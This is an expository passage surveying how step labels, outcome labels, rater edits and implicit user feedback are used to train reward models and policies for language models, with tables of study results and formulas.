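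Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared human, Monte Carlo and AI-judged labels by training 7-billion-parameter reward models from the same starting model. They tested the models on ProcessBench and best-of-8. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. Best-of-8 measures how often the highest-reward solution out of eight has the right final answer.

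| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (the older Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, even though they covered the fewest solutions, and their advantage was largest on competition problems. On easy school problems, the larger Monte Carlo set did better than the human labels (74.0 against 68.2). The AI judge's labels and that Monte Carlo set cover the same solutions, so they can be compared fairly. The human-labelled solutions came from a different collection, so the human advantage is harder to interpret.

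On best-of-8, the order of the first three rows reverses, though the differences are small. Every reward model did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 checking only the final answer. The policy often reached the right answer through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. A reward model that detects the faulty step lowers the solution's score, which counts against the model on best-of-8 because the answer is right. Some published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely scoring the answer instead of the steps.

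A direct comparison between large models shows the same split. Zhang and colleagues' own 72-billion-parameter step model scored 69.3% on best-of-8, and an outcome model of the same size scored 68.9%. On ProcessBench, the step model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. Step labels added almost nothing here for selecting answers, but they made a very large difference for checking whether the reasoning is sound.

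Human labels are no longer the obvious choice even for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions in which Monte Carlo estimation and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. A reward model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, found errors about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labels filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. Their AI judge was weak by current standards. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the error.

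More recent work mostly agrees with this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that automatically generated labels can be worse than human or AI-judged ones and that filtering for consensus helps, but it cites Zhang's study for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce both the noise and the computing cost of Monte Carlo labels. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* points out that human labels still have the advantage of not depending on the abilities of one particular policy. The Monte Carlo label for a step with a wrong division, for example, can change when a stronger model finishes the solution, even though the step is still wrong.

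### Can outcome labels be enough in theory?

Many whole-response labels, taken together, can reveal which step was at fault. Suppose one response contains steps P and Q and earns 5 points, and another contains P and R and earns 3. If a response's score is the sum of the points for its steps, R must be worth 2 points less than Q.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) formalized this idea in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They fitted a score for every step so that the scores in each response add up to its label, then trained the policy on those scores. They proved that this needs more data than training on true step rewards would, but only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The data must contain the steps that a good policy would take, but not every combination of them. The result also holds for pairwise preferences if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

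A polynomial factor can still be expensive. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the exact price. With $n$ labelled responses of $H$ steps, where $C$ measures how well the data covers the best policy's steps, the shortfall from the best policy is of the order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

Rewarding every step removes one factor of $H$, the number of steps, from the bound on the shortfall. Rewarding only the whole response therefore takes about $H^2$ times as many responses to reach the same shortfall, or 100 times as many for a ten-step solution. This is a worst case, and Ren and Xie proved that no method can avoid it in general.

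Learning from outcomes is much harder when a response's score isn't the sum of its steps' scores. Ren and Xie showed that if a response has value only when every step is right, learning from outcomes may take a number of examples proportional to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million. A failure then shows only that at least one step was wrong. Mathematical proofs are like this, and so is medical advice in which one wrong dose makes the rest worthless.

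Whether that bound matters in practice depends on how good the policy already is. If it gets each step right half the time, about one 20-step solution in a million succeeds, so the outcome labels are almost all identical. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, 36% of solutions succeed, and the labels vary enough to learn from. This may be why training on final answers works well for strong models, even though correct mathematics needs every step to be right.

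*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that collect new data as they learn. It constructs a task where, even with just two steps, outcome labels need exponentially more data than step rewards as the number of features in the reward grows. It also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the policy may get stuck where it collects nothing informative. Standard RLHF similarly separates the two stages, although developers usually go back for new labels.

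All three theoretical papers assume that step rewards are correct on average. Real step labels are noisier and cost more, so the advantage of collecting them is smaller than the formulas imply. The assumption that a response's reward is the sum of its step rewards is also doubtful for human preferences, since a rater who likes nine sentences and finds the tenth offensive may not give the response nine-tenths of the marks.

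Jia and colleagues also proved that a policy can safely learn from the change in the chance of success at each step, but that learning from the chance itself can produce a bad policy. This bears on Monte Carlo labels. If the chance of a right answer is 90% after the first step and 30% after both the second and the third, rewarding the chance itself gives the second and third steps 0.3 each, even though the third did no harm. Rewarding the change gives them −0.6 and 0, so only the second is penalized. Wu's toxicity rewards also measured changes.

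### Finer rewards from whole-response labels

If outcome labels contain some information about the parts of a response, a developer can try to extract it without asking raters for anything new. Methods for doing this differ in how they divide the score among the parts.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from the observation that a reward model produces an output at every token, but ordinary training uses only the last one. The earlier outputs are close to noise. When Nikulkov showed ordinary reward models only the first half of each response in a pair, they picked the better one between 48% and 60% of the time. He added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. The main one is

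$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k} \left(r(x, y_{0..k}) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

where $y_{0..k}$ is the response up to token $k$. It trains the output at each token to predict the final score, which training treats as fixed in this term. The other term discourages jumps between neighbouring tokens. The change from one token to the next then serves as that token's reward, and the changes add up to the final score. In one example, a model had to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 where 8 belonged. The score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

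With the largest model, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on complete ones. Some small models gained much less. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on final answers scored 44.9. Nikulkov compares this with the 78.3 scored by Zhang's step-labelled model, which is nine times larger. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels, which scored 56.5, is a fairer comparison, though it started from a model specialised in mathematics. In both comparisons, the model trained on step labels was better at finding errors.

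Nikulkov also trained policies with PPO, and an AI judge preferred the new method's responses 33.7% of the time and the ordinary ones 34.3%. The policy still received its reward on the last token, so this result doesn't show whether token rewards help. The new outputs replaced the value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% when no separate value model was trained.

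*SCAR* (2025) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The reward model scores the response with some segments left out, and each segment is credited with the average difference it makes to the score. Suppose the reward model gives B's first sentence alone 1 point, the second alone −1, both together 0.4 and an empty response 0. The first sentence adds 1 when it comes first and 1.4 when it joins the second, so its credit is 1.2. The second sentence's credit is −0.8, and the two add up to the original 0.4. SCAR trained policies faster and to a higher reward than ordinary RLHF on three tasks, though a higher reward doesn't guarantee a better response. An exact calculation for ten segments also needs 1,024 scores, and the reward model has to score fragments unlike anything in its training data.

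Other methods divide responses into parts during training. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards* gives each segment its own score, combines the scores into one for the whole response, and fits the result to ordinary preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Another approach calculates token rewards from the probability ratio used in DPO. Nikulkov found that this approach judged half-finished responses well with small models, but was 6 to 11 points less accurate than ordinary reward models on complete ones.

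The newest methods for mathematics need very few labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, judge every step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right, and they rewarded only that prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so the training also improved its step judgements. A 4-billion-parameter model did well on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor outcome labels.

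These results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. In mathematics, the outcome label is almost always correct because a program can compare the final answer with a known one, whereas a rater's overall preference reflects only what the rater noticed. A rater who skims answer B may well miss the error about oxygen, and if most raters miss errors like it, no method of dividing up their scores will identify those errors. Asking raters to check each sentence gives them a reason to look for such errors.

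## What changes when raters correct a response instead of judging it?

When raters correct a response, the developer can see where the original went wrong and has a better version to train on. But in a direct test with human raters, training on corrections was barely better than training on marks. Raters who correct text also tend to change things that weren't wrong.

### What an edit contains

Answer B, on atmospheric gases, includes the false statement that oxygen makes up 78% of dry air. A rater who changes "Oxygen" to "Nitrogen" marks a location for the error, supplies a better answer and implies a preference for the new version. That location is not the only possible one, because changing "78%" to "21%" would also correct the statement.

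Developers can train on an edit in at least four ways, each with its own assumption.

| Method | What the developer trains on | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The new version | The new version is good, not just better |
| Preference pair | Both versions | The new version is better than the old one |
| Token weights | The old version, word by word | The words the rater left alone are right |
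| Edit distance as a cost | The old version and the amount of change | Worse responses need more changes |

Imitation is ordinary fine-tuning on the new version, $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_t \log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected response makes every word of it more likely, including any faults the rater missed. Pairing the correction with the original as preference data requires less of the rater, because even a partial correction is better than the original. If the developer uses DPO, the words before the first change have the same probability in both versions and cancel out, so training acts only on the changed words and what follows them.

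Token weights apply to the original response, $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} = -\sum_t \delta_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The weight $\delta_t$ is positive for words the rater left alone and negative for words the rater changed. For the first correction of B, training would make "Oxygen" less likely and all the other words in the response more likely, including "78%".

The fourth method trains a model to predict how much editing a response will need, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce that amount. A common measure is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the response. Answer B has 18 words, so replacing one gives a value of 0.06. If the rater deletes the whole false sentence instead, the value is 0.44, eight times as high for the same fault.

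Real editors also differ in how much they change. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs and scored each one before and after. The correlation between the initial score and the amount of editing was −0.31, so the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in editing. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. A model trained to predict edit distance would therefore partly learn the habits of individual editors.

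### Marking and correcting translations

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared correcting machine translations with marking the wrong words in them. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on English-to-German translations of TED talks. Each marked 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement on the share of words each rater marked or changed in a sentence. Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting. Raters were also more consistent with themselves when correcting (0.82 against 0.52). One likely reason is that raters who correct a sentence keep going until it is acceptable, whereas raters who mark errors have to decide how bad a word must be before they mark it.

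These figures show only that raters agreed on how much was wrong. Two raters who marked entirely different words would count as agreeing perfectly if they marked the same number of words. The figures also come from 15 repeated sentences, and the raters always corrected before they marked, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The raters changed far more than they marked. They left 26% of sentences alone when marking but only 0.3% (3 of 1,035) when correcting. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute much of this to over-editing. In one example, the system translated "thick forest" with a German word for thick that doesn't suit forests. The rater fixed that, but also replaced the correct verb "war" ("was") with a longer phrase. A developer who used this edit as a preference pair would train the model to prefer both changes.

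Marking also makes some sentences look better than they are, because raters can't highlight a missing word and have no obvious way to mark words in the wrong order. In one sentence, the system left out "ordinarily" and the rater didn't mark the omission. Several raters asked for a way to mark both kinds of error. When raters could choose between marking and correcting, they chose marking for 62% of sentences, and many said they corrected when a sentence needed insertions or reordering.

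Raters also miss errors when they correct a response. In one example, the system changed the name of a program, cadnano, to "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which a rater fixes the more obvious mistakes and overlooks a fluent one. A model trained to imitate the corrected text would learn the wrong name.

They then fine-tuned the translation system on about 1,040 sentences from each method, using imitation for the corrections and token weights of +0.5 and −0.5 for the marks. The table gives three automatic scores that compare the system's output with human translations. TER counts the edits needed to match the human version, so lower is better. Higher is better for BLEU and METEOR.

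| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One-fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Corrections and marks differed significantly only on METEOR. The row with one-fifth of the corrections represents about the same rater effort as the full set of marks, so marking was at least as good a use of the raters' time. Random marks produced nearly half the improvement in TER, so some of the gain didn't depend on the raters' knowledge.

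Kreutzer and colleagues also gave all the words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share the rater had corrected. This matched the full corrections on all three measures. The result is hard to interpret because the paper's formula gives more weight to sentences with more corrections, the opposite of what one would expect. Otherwise, it would suggest that the raters' replacement words added nothing.

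In a human evaluation, three judges preferred the system trained on corrections to the untrained one in 49% of cases and thought it worse in 35%. For the system trained on marks, the figures were 43% and 36%. These results slightly favour corrections, but 120 translations per system are too few to be conclusive. The automatic measures may also undervalue corrections, because training on over-edited data moves the system's wording away from that of the reference translations.

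### Letting the model write the correction

Raters can mark the faults and leave the rewriting to the model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered difficult questions about a document. Four raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in its responses and gave their reasons, mostly by ticking boxes. The same model then rewrote each response, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. Rewriting 277 responses this way produced 1,303 steps.

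CH-Wang and colleagues built four kinds of preference pair from this material and trained a separate policy on each. They had human judges compare the policies' responses, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players.

| Kind of pair | Rejected version | Chosen version | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the gap to the top policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | Sampled response the rater liked less | Sampled response the rater liked more | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
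| First edits | Original | Original with the first fault rewritten | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Full rewrites | Original | Final version | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits | Each version | The next version | 1,303 | 1634 | (top policy) |

The untrained model scored 1383. Stepwise edits led ordinary pairs by 169 points, which implies an expected win rate of 73%, with an interval from 51% to 81%. The interval is wide because the judges made only 263 comparisons among seven policies, about 13 per pairing. An automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger and more certain lead, with stepwise edits at 1629 and ordinary pairs at 1376.

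The intermediate steps added little. Stepwise edits scored 22 points higher than full rewrites, an expected win rate of 53%, but the difference wasn't significant. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the stepwise data to 277 pairs, the policy still scored 1620. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing a response with an improved version of itself, with or without the versions in between.

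CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the edit-based policies on the final rewrites, which gave them an advantage. That probably doesn't explain the result, since this fine-tuning alone left the model at 1377. A bigger weakness is that the study didn't train a policy on rewrites made without the raters' marks. The model might have improved its responses nearly as much by looking for faults itself.

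*Can AI writing be salvaged?* includes a comparison of this kind for creative writing. In some paragraphs, AI models rewrote passages that professional writers had chosen to edit, and in others, they rewrote passages that the models had picked. Judges gave both sets of paragraphs the same average rank, 1.99 out of 3. The human choice of passages made no visible difference because the quality of the models' rewriting was the limiting factor. But those models received only the passage and the type of fault, whereas CH-Wang's raters gave more specific reasons.

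CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would improve the strongest models, which are far more capable than the one they tested.

### Why nearly identical pairs can break DPO

CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail catastrophically on stepwise edits. When they compared several losses on each kind of pair, a DPO variant designed for very similar responses worked best on all the edit-based pairs. Ordinary DPO worked best only on pairs of separately sampled responses.

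DPO rewards a growing gap between the two versions, even if both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen version by 10 and that of the rejected version by 30. With a typical setting ($\beta = 0.1$), the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen version has become about 22,000 times less likely.

This is a particular danger with edits because the two versions share so many words. In answer B, the words "makes up about 78% of dry air" follow "Nitrogen" in the corrected version and "Oxygen" in the original. DPO trains the model to make those words more likely after "Nitrogen" and less likely after "Oxygen", and the two contexts are similar enough for the updates to interfere.

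*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a similar problem. Formatting tokens appeared in both the chosen and rejected responses, and training on them could make the model repeat its endings or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that DPO was pushing the probability of the same tokens both up and down, so it excluded them from the loss. It also added an imitation loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response from becoming less likely.

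### Learning from users' edits

People who use AI to draft emails or code often correct the result for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to learn from these corrections by imitation, by preference pairs and by treating edit distance as a penalty. Its ideal policy, $\pi_\star$, produces responses that need little editing and stays close to the starting model.

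The analysis assumes that users edit towards this ideal in a particular way. If $q(y' \mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user turns response $y$ into $y'$, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Misra and colleagues assume that if the ideal policy is, say, nine times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are nine times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. Users can therefore make a response worse, but they do so less often than they improve it. The paper shows that under this assumption, the edits also follow the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies using them as preference pairs.

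They also assume that a user always has a chance of at least $\gamma$ of producing the ideal response in one edit. A round of editing then shrinks the distance between the actual and ideal distributions of responses to at most $1-\gamma$ of its previous size. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% of the distance remains after one round.

None of the three methods is always best, because they fail in different circumstances. Imitation can only be as good as the edited text, so if users fix only part of the problem, more data won't fix the rest. The guarantees for preference pairs and the cost method don't have this limit, but they require data that covers the kinds of response a good policy might give. The cost method also works best when a simple function can predict the amount of editing.

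Misra and colleagues tested some of this with simulated users. A Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them to fit hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". A thorough user applied every preference, while a partial user applied only a random few at a time. The table shows the average edit distance (lower is better) in later tests, where the user was always thorough.

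| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus imitation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped much more when the training edits came from a thorough user, at least for summaries. DPO did better than imitation when the edits were partial, but in one case it did worse than no training. Misra and colleagues noticed that DPO policies tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and they trimmed the repetition before scoring.

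Adding an imitation loss to DPO gave by far the best summaries, which is consistent with Meta's reason for adding one. It improved emails little when the training edits were partial. The last method in the table keeps the separately trained policies and gradually favors whichever one users edit least. It never came first but was always close to the best method.

Misra and colleagues left the reinforcement learning method that minimizes edit distance out of their experiments because they found it hard to implement. They used edit distance only to choose among the trained policies. The simulated users worked from a fixed list, whereas people may stop early, overlook an error or rewrite a sentence out of habit. Misra and colleagues call for a study with people.

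### Edits in large datasets

Meta added an editing step when collecting preference data for Llama 3. After choosing the better of two responses, raters could improve it themselves or tell the model what to change. Part of the data therefore has three ranked responses, with the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

For tasks that used tools such as a search engine, Meta's raters worked on one message at a time. They chose the better of two messages, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from that message, so an early mistake was less likely to spoil the rest of the example. Meta first trained the model on synthetic tool-use data so that raters would have less to correct.

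In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of raters commented on each response, and a separate group edited the response to address the comments. The dataset includes edits of 14,461 responses. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most raters had called perfect or unhelpful, because the unhelpful ones would have needed a complete rewrite.

At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. Their edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because deleting text is less work than writing it. They had tasks redone and kept 3,274 cases with both a bad edit and a good one. Good edits also lengthened programming responses by 782 characters on average, often by adding code comments and explanations, so a reward model trained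 to prefer edited code could learn to favor length.

NVIDIA used this data to train a model that revises other models' responses. When trained only to imitate the human edits, the model left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear problems. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model can predict most of the words in an edited response by copying. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the editing model from returning responses unchanged, but the score on Arena-Hard rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error.

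The full system, which writes several drafts and revises each one, beat the original model on 16 of 44 prompts in a human evaluation, lost on 7 and tied on 21. This is encouraging, but chance could produce a difference this large (p of about 0.09).

### Is the edited version always better?

Most of these methods assume that an edit improves the response, and *Can AI writing be salvaged?* tested that assumption. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing which was which: the AI's original, another writer's edit and an AI edit. Across 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time.

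The average ranks were 1.50 for the writer's edit and 2.51 for the original. These figures imply that judges ranked the original above the edit roughly 15% to 24% of the time. Some of that is a difference in taste, since the judges agreed only moderately with one another. The assumption that the edit is better than the original still held up well compared with ordinary preference data, where disagreement between raters can limit accuracy to 60% to 70%. But these were trained writers improving creative prose, and the translation study suggests that less careful editing would produce more changes that make no difference or do harm.

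A set of edits can improve a response overall even if some of the individual edits don't. CH-Wang and colleagues doubt that every step in their rewriting process is an improvement, because a half-edited response may be inconsistent in style or purpose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu examined this in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) with a reward model trained on an expanded version of the writers' edits. When they applied the edits one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 points out of 10 with each edit. The reward model was trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them, so it hadn't learned this pattern from half-edited examples. But its training treated edited text as better, so its scores aren't independent evidence that each edit helped.

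### What a reward model learns from edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 of their 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs. The editors had also scored both versions in each pair. On five collections of human judgements about writing, a model trained on both the pairs and the scores was right 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 60.5% for Skywork, a general reward model. Training on the pairs alone gave 67.7% and on the scores alone 73.4%, so the editors' scores added more than the preference implied by the edit.

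Much of the benchmark is easier than it sounds. On one collection, which pairs human writing with AI imitations, the reward model scored 99.8%, but a program built to detect AI text scored 100%. On ordinary users' choices between chatbot responses, the reward model scored 51.0%, about chance and below Skywork's 55.8%. It had learned the preferences of trained writers, which a developer may not want.

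The reward model was still useful for choosing between versions of a draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 revisions of each draft and had professional writers rank the revision the reward model scored highest, a random revision and the original. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the top-scored revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the original. The writers' rankings matched the order of the reward model's scores in 66% of pairs, or 72% when the scores differed by more than one point.

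### When the rater writes the whole response

Raters are most actively involved when they write a response from scratch, which is called a demonstration. A developer can train a model to imitate the demonstration, but has no original response to compare it with and no record of what a model got wrong. The developer could pair it with a model's response, but the two would differ in many ways at once.

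Demonstrations have an advantage over edits because the model's draft doesn't limit them. Editors tend to keep the structure and wording they start with, as Kreutzer and colleagues found with translations. Chakrabarty and colleagues faced a similar limit when they wanted to score professional writing, because their reward model's training data contained only AI paragraphs and edited versions of them. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 by creative-writing students, and chose the fixed scores themselves, 10 for the authors and 7.5 for the students.

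After retraining, the reward model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and AI models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. The test included other work by the five authors used in training, so the model may partly have recognised their styles.

Demonstrations made up only a small part of Llama 3's fine-tuning data. Most of it came from models, and people wrote 2.4% of the examples for languages other than English. Meta judged it largely impractical to have people write examples for very long documents, because reading the documents was slow and tedious, so it relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to write them.

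## Can preferences be inferred from ordinary use?

People's ordinary use of a chatbot contains information about what they want, but developers have to guess at much of its meaning. Training on this data has mostly brought small gains, and it probably contributed to a well-known failure at OpenAI.

Signals from ordinary use range from feedback buttons to behaviour that users did not mean as feedback. Suppose a user asks for the three most common gases in the atmosphere and gets answer B, which gives a false figure for oxygen.

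| What the user does next | Likely meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-down | The response is bad | The user disliked its tone |
| Writes "Isn't that nitrogen?" | The response contains an error | The user is mistaken (though not here) |
| Asks again in other words | The response missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Regenerates the response | The response is bad | The user is curious about alternatives |
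| Copies the response | The response is useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Leaves | The response settled the question | The user gave up |

In Metz and colleagues' terms, all of this feedback is volunteered, so the sample is skewed. A user's silence is also hard to interpret, whereas a missing label from a paid rater means only that nobody asked for one. When a chatbot shows two responses and asks which is better, it is requesting feedback, though users can ignore the question.

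### From a conversation log to training data

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, built preference pairs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models:

1. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision.
2. When a user was dissatisfied, the criticised response became the rejected one, and the conversation before it became the prompt.
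3. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers.
4. GPT-4 wrote a new response to fit that summary, which became the chosen one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In each pair, a real user had objected to the rejected response but had never seen the chosen one. In a sample checked by Shi and colleagues, just over 70% of GPT-4's new responses fitted the user's wishes better than the originals.

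A cheaper method is to pair the response before a complaint with the one after it. This assumes, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) states, that users' interventions lead, on average, to responses they like better. The assumption can fail in individual cases, because the model may misunderstand or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a reward model to compare responses before and after complaints. Even with the complaint included in its input, the reward model scored the later response higher only 74% of the time in WildChat and 58% in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots.

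Developers can also give each response its own label. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' replies into five levels, from rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral level and trained a reward model by ordinal regression on the remaining 186,000 responses, scored from 1 to 4.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the policy directly on single good and bad labels. It starts from the same quantity as DPO, the change in a response's log-probability since training began:

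$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO compares this value for two responses to the same prompt. KTO compares it with a baseline $z$, which estimates how far the policy has moved from the starting model overall. With equal weights for good and bad labels, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - r)\big)$$

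where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 10 above the baseline, the loss is 0.27 for a good label and 0.73 for a bad one. Training therefore pushes good responses above the baseline and bad ones below it. *MR-Align* (2025) notes that KTO copes well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels, which suits user feedback. In its own experiments, *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods that need pairs. But a pair holds the prompt constant and a single label doesn't, so a bad label may reflect a hard question or a demanding user.

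Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no labels at all. They show the model the user's next message, $o$, and recalculate the probability of every token in its original response. The reward for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. Once the prompt includes the complaint, the extra words become less likely. If a word's probability falls from 30% to 3%, its reward is −2.3. An unrelated message barely changes the probabilities, so the rewards stay close to zero. If the model interprets the complaint correctly, the method assigns credit to individual tokens without anyone having to mark them.

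### What does silence mean?

A user who doesn't copy a response may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, therefore treat copying as the result of two things, liking the response and being inclined to act on it:

$$P(\text{copied}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{acts})$$

Suppose users like 80% of responses to both factual questions and casual chat. They copy half of the factual responses they like but only 5% of the chat responses they like.

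| | Factual questions | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 80% | 80% |
| Copied | 40% | 4% |
| Liked, among responses not copied | 67% | 79% |

If a developer treats every uncopied response as bad, the reward model will learn that factual responses are ten times as likely to be good, and most of the responses labeled bad will be ones that users liked.

Wang and colleagues train one model to predict whether a user likes a response and another to predict whether the user will copy a response they like. They then use both to estimate the chance that a user liked each uncopied response. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated chances are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the log records only copying, which depends on both probabilities multiplied together. A copying rate of 40% could mean that users like 80% of responses and copy half of those, or that they like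 50% and copy 80% of those. Separating the two requires assumptions that can't be tested with the copying data. Wang and colleagues also simulated the copying from datasets with explicit ratings, so their experiments don't show how well the method works with real users.

### How often do replies contain feedback?

Estimates of how often users' replies contain feedback differ widely, even for the same collection of conversations. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 replies from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about 90% of replies.

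The main reason for the difference is probably that Liu and colleagues counted rephrased questions and requests for missing information as feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for an explicit judgement. The smaller sample also drew nearly half of its replies from the fifth turn or later, where feedback is most common. By Shi and colleagues' criteria, about 13% of multi-turn WildChat conversations contain a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

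Automatic detection can miss much of the feedback in conversations. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, it found 36% of the replies that contained feedback, and 61% of the replies it flagged did contain feedback.

Some feedback is also useful only for the person who gave it. For example, a user may ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that 48% should.

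### Does training on replies help?

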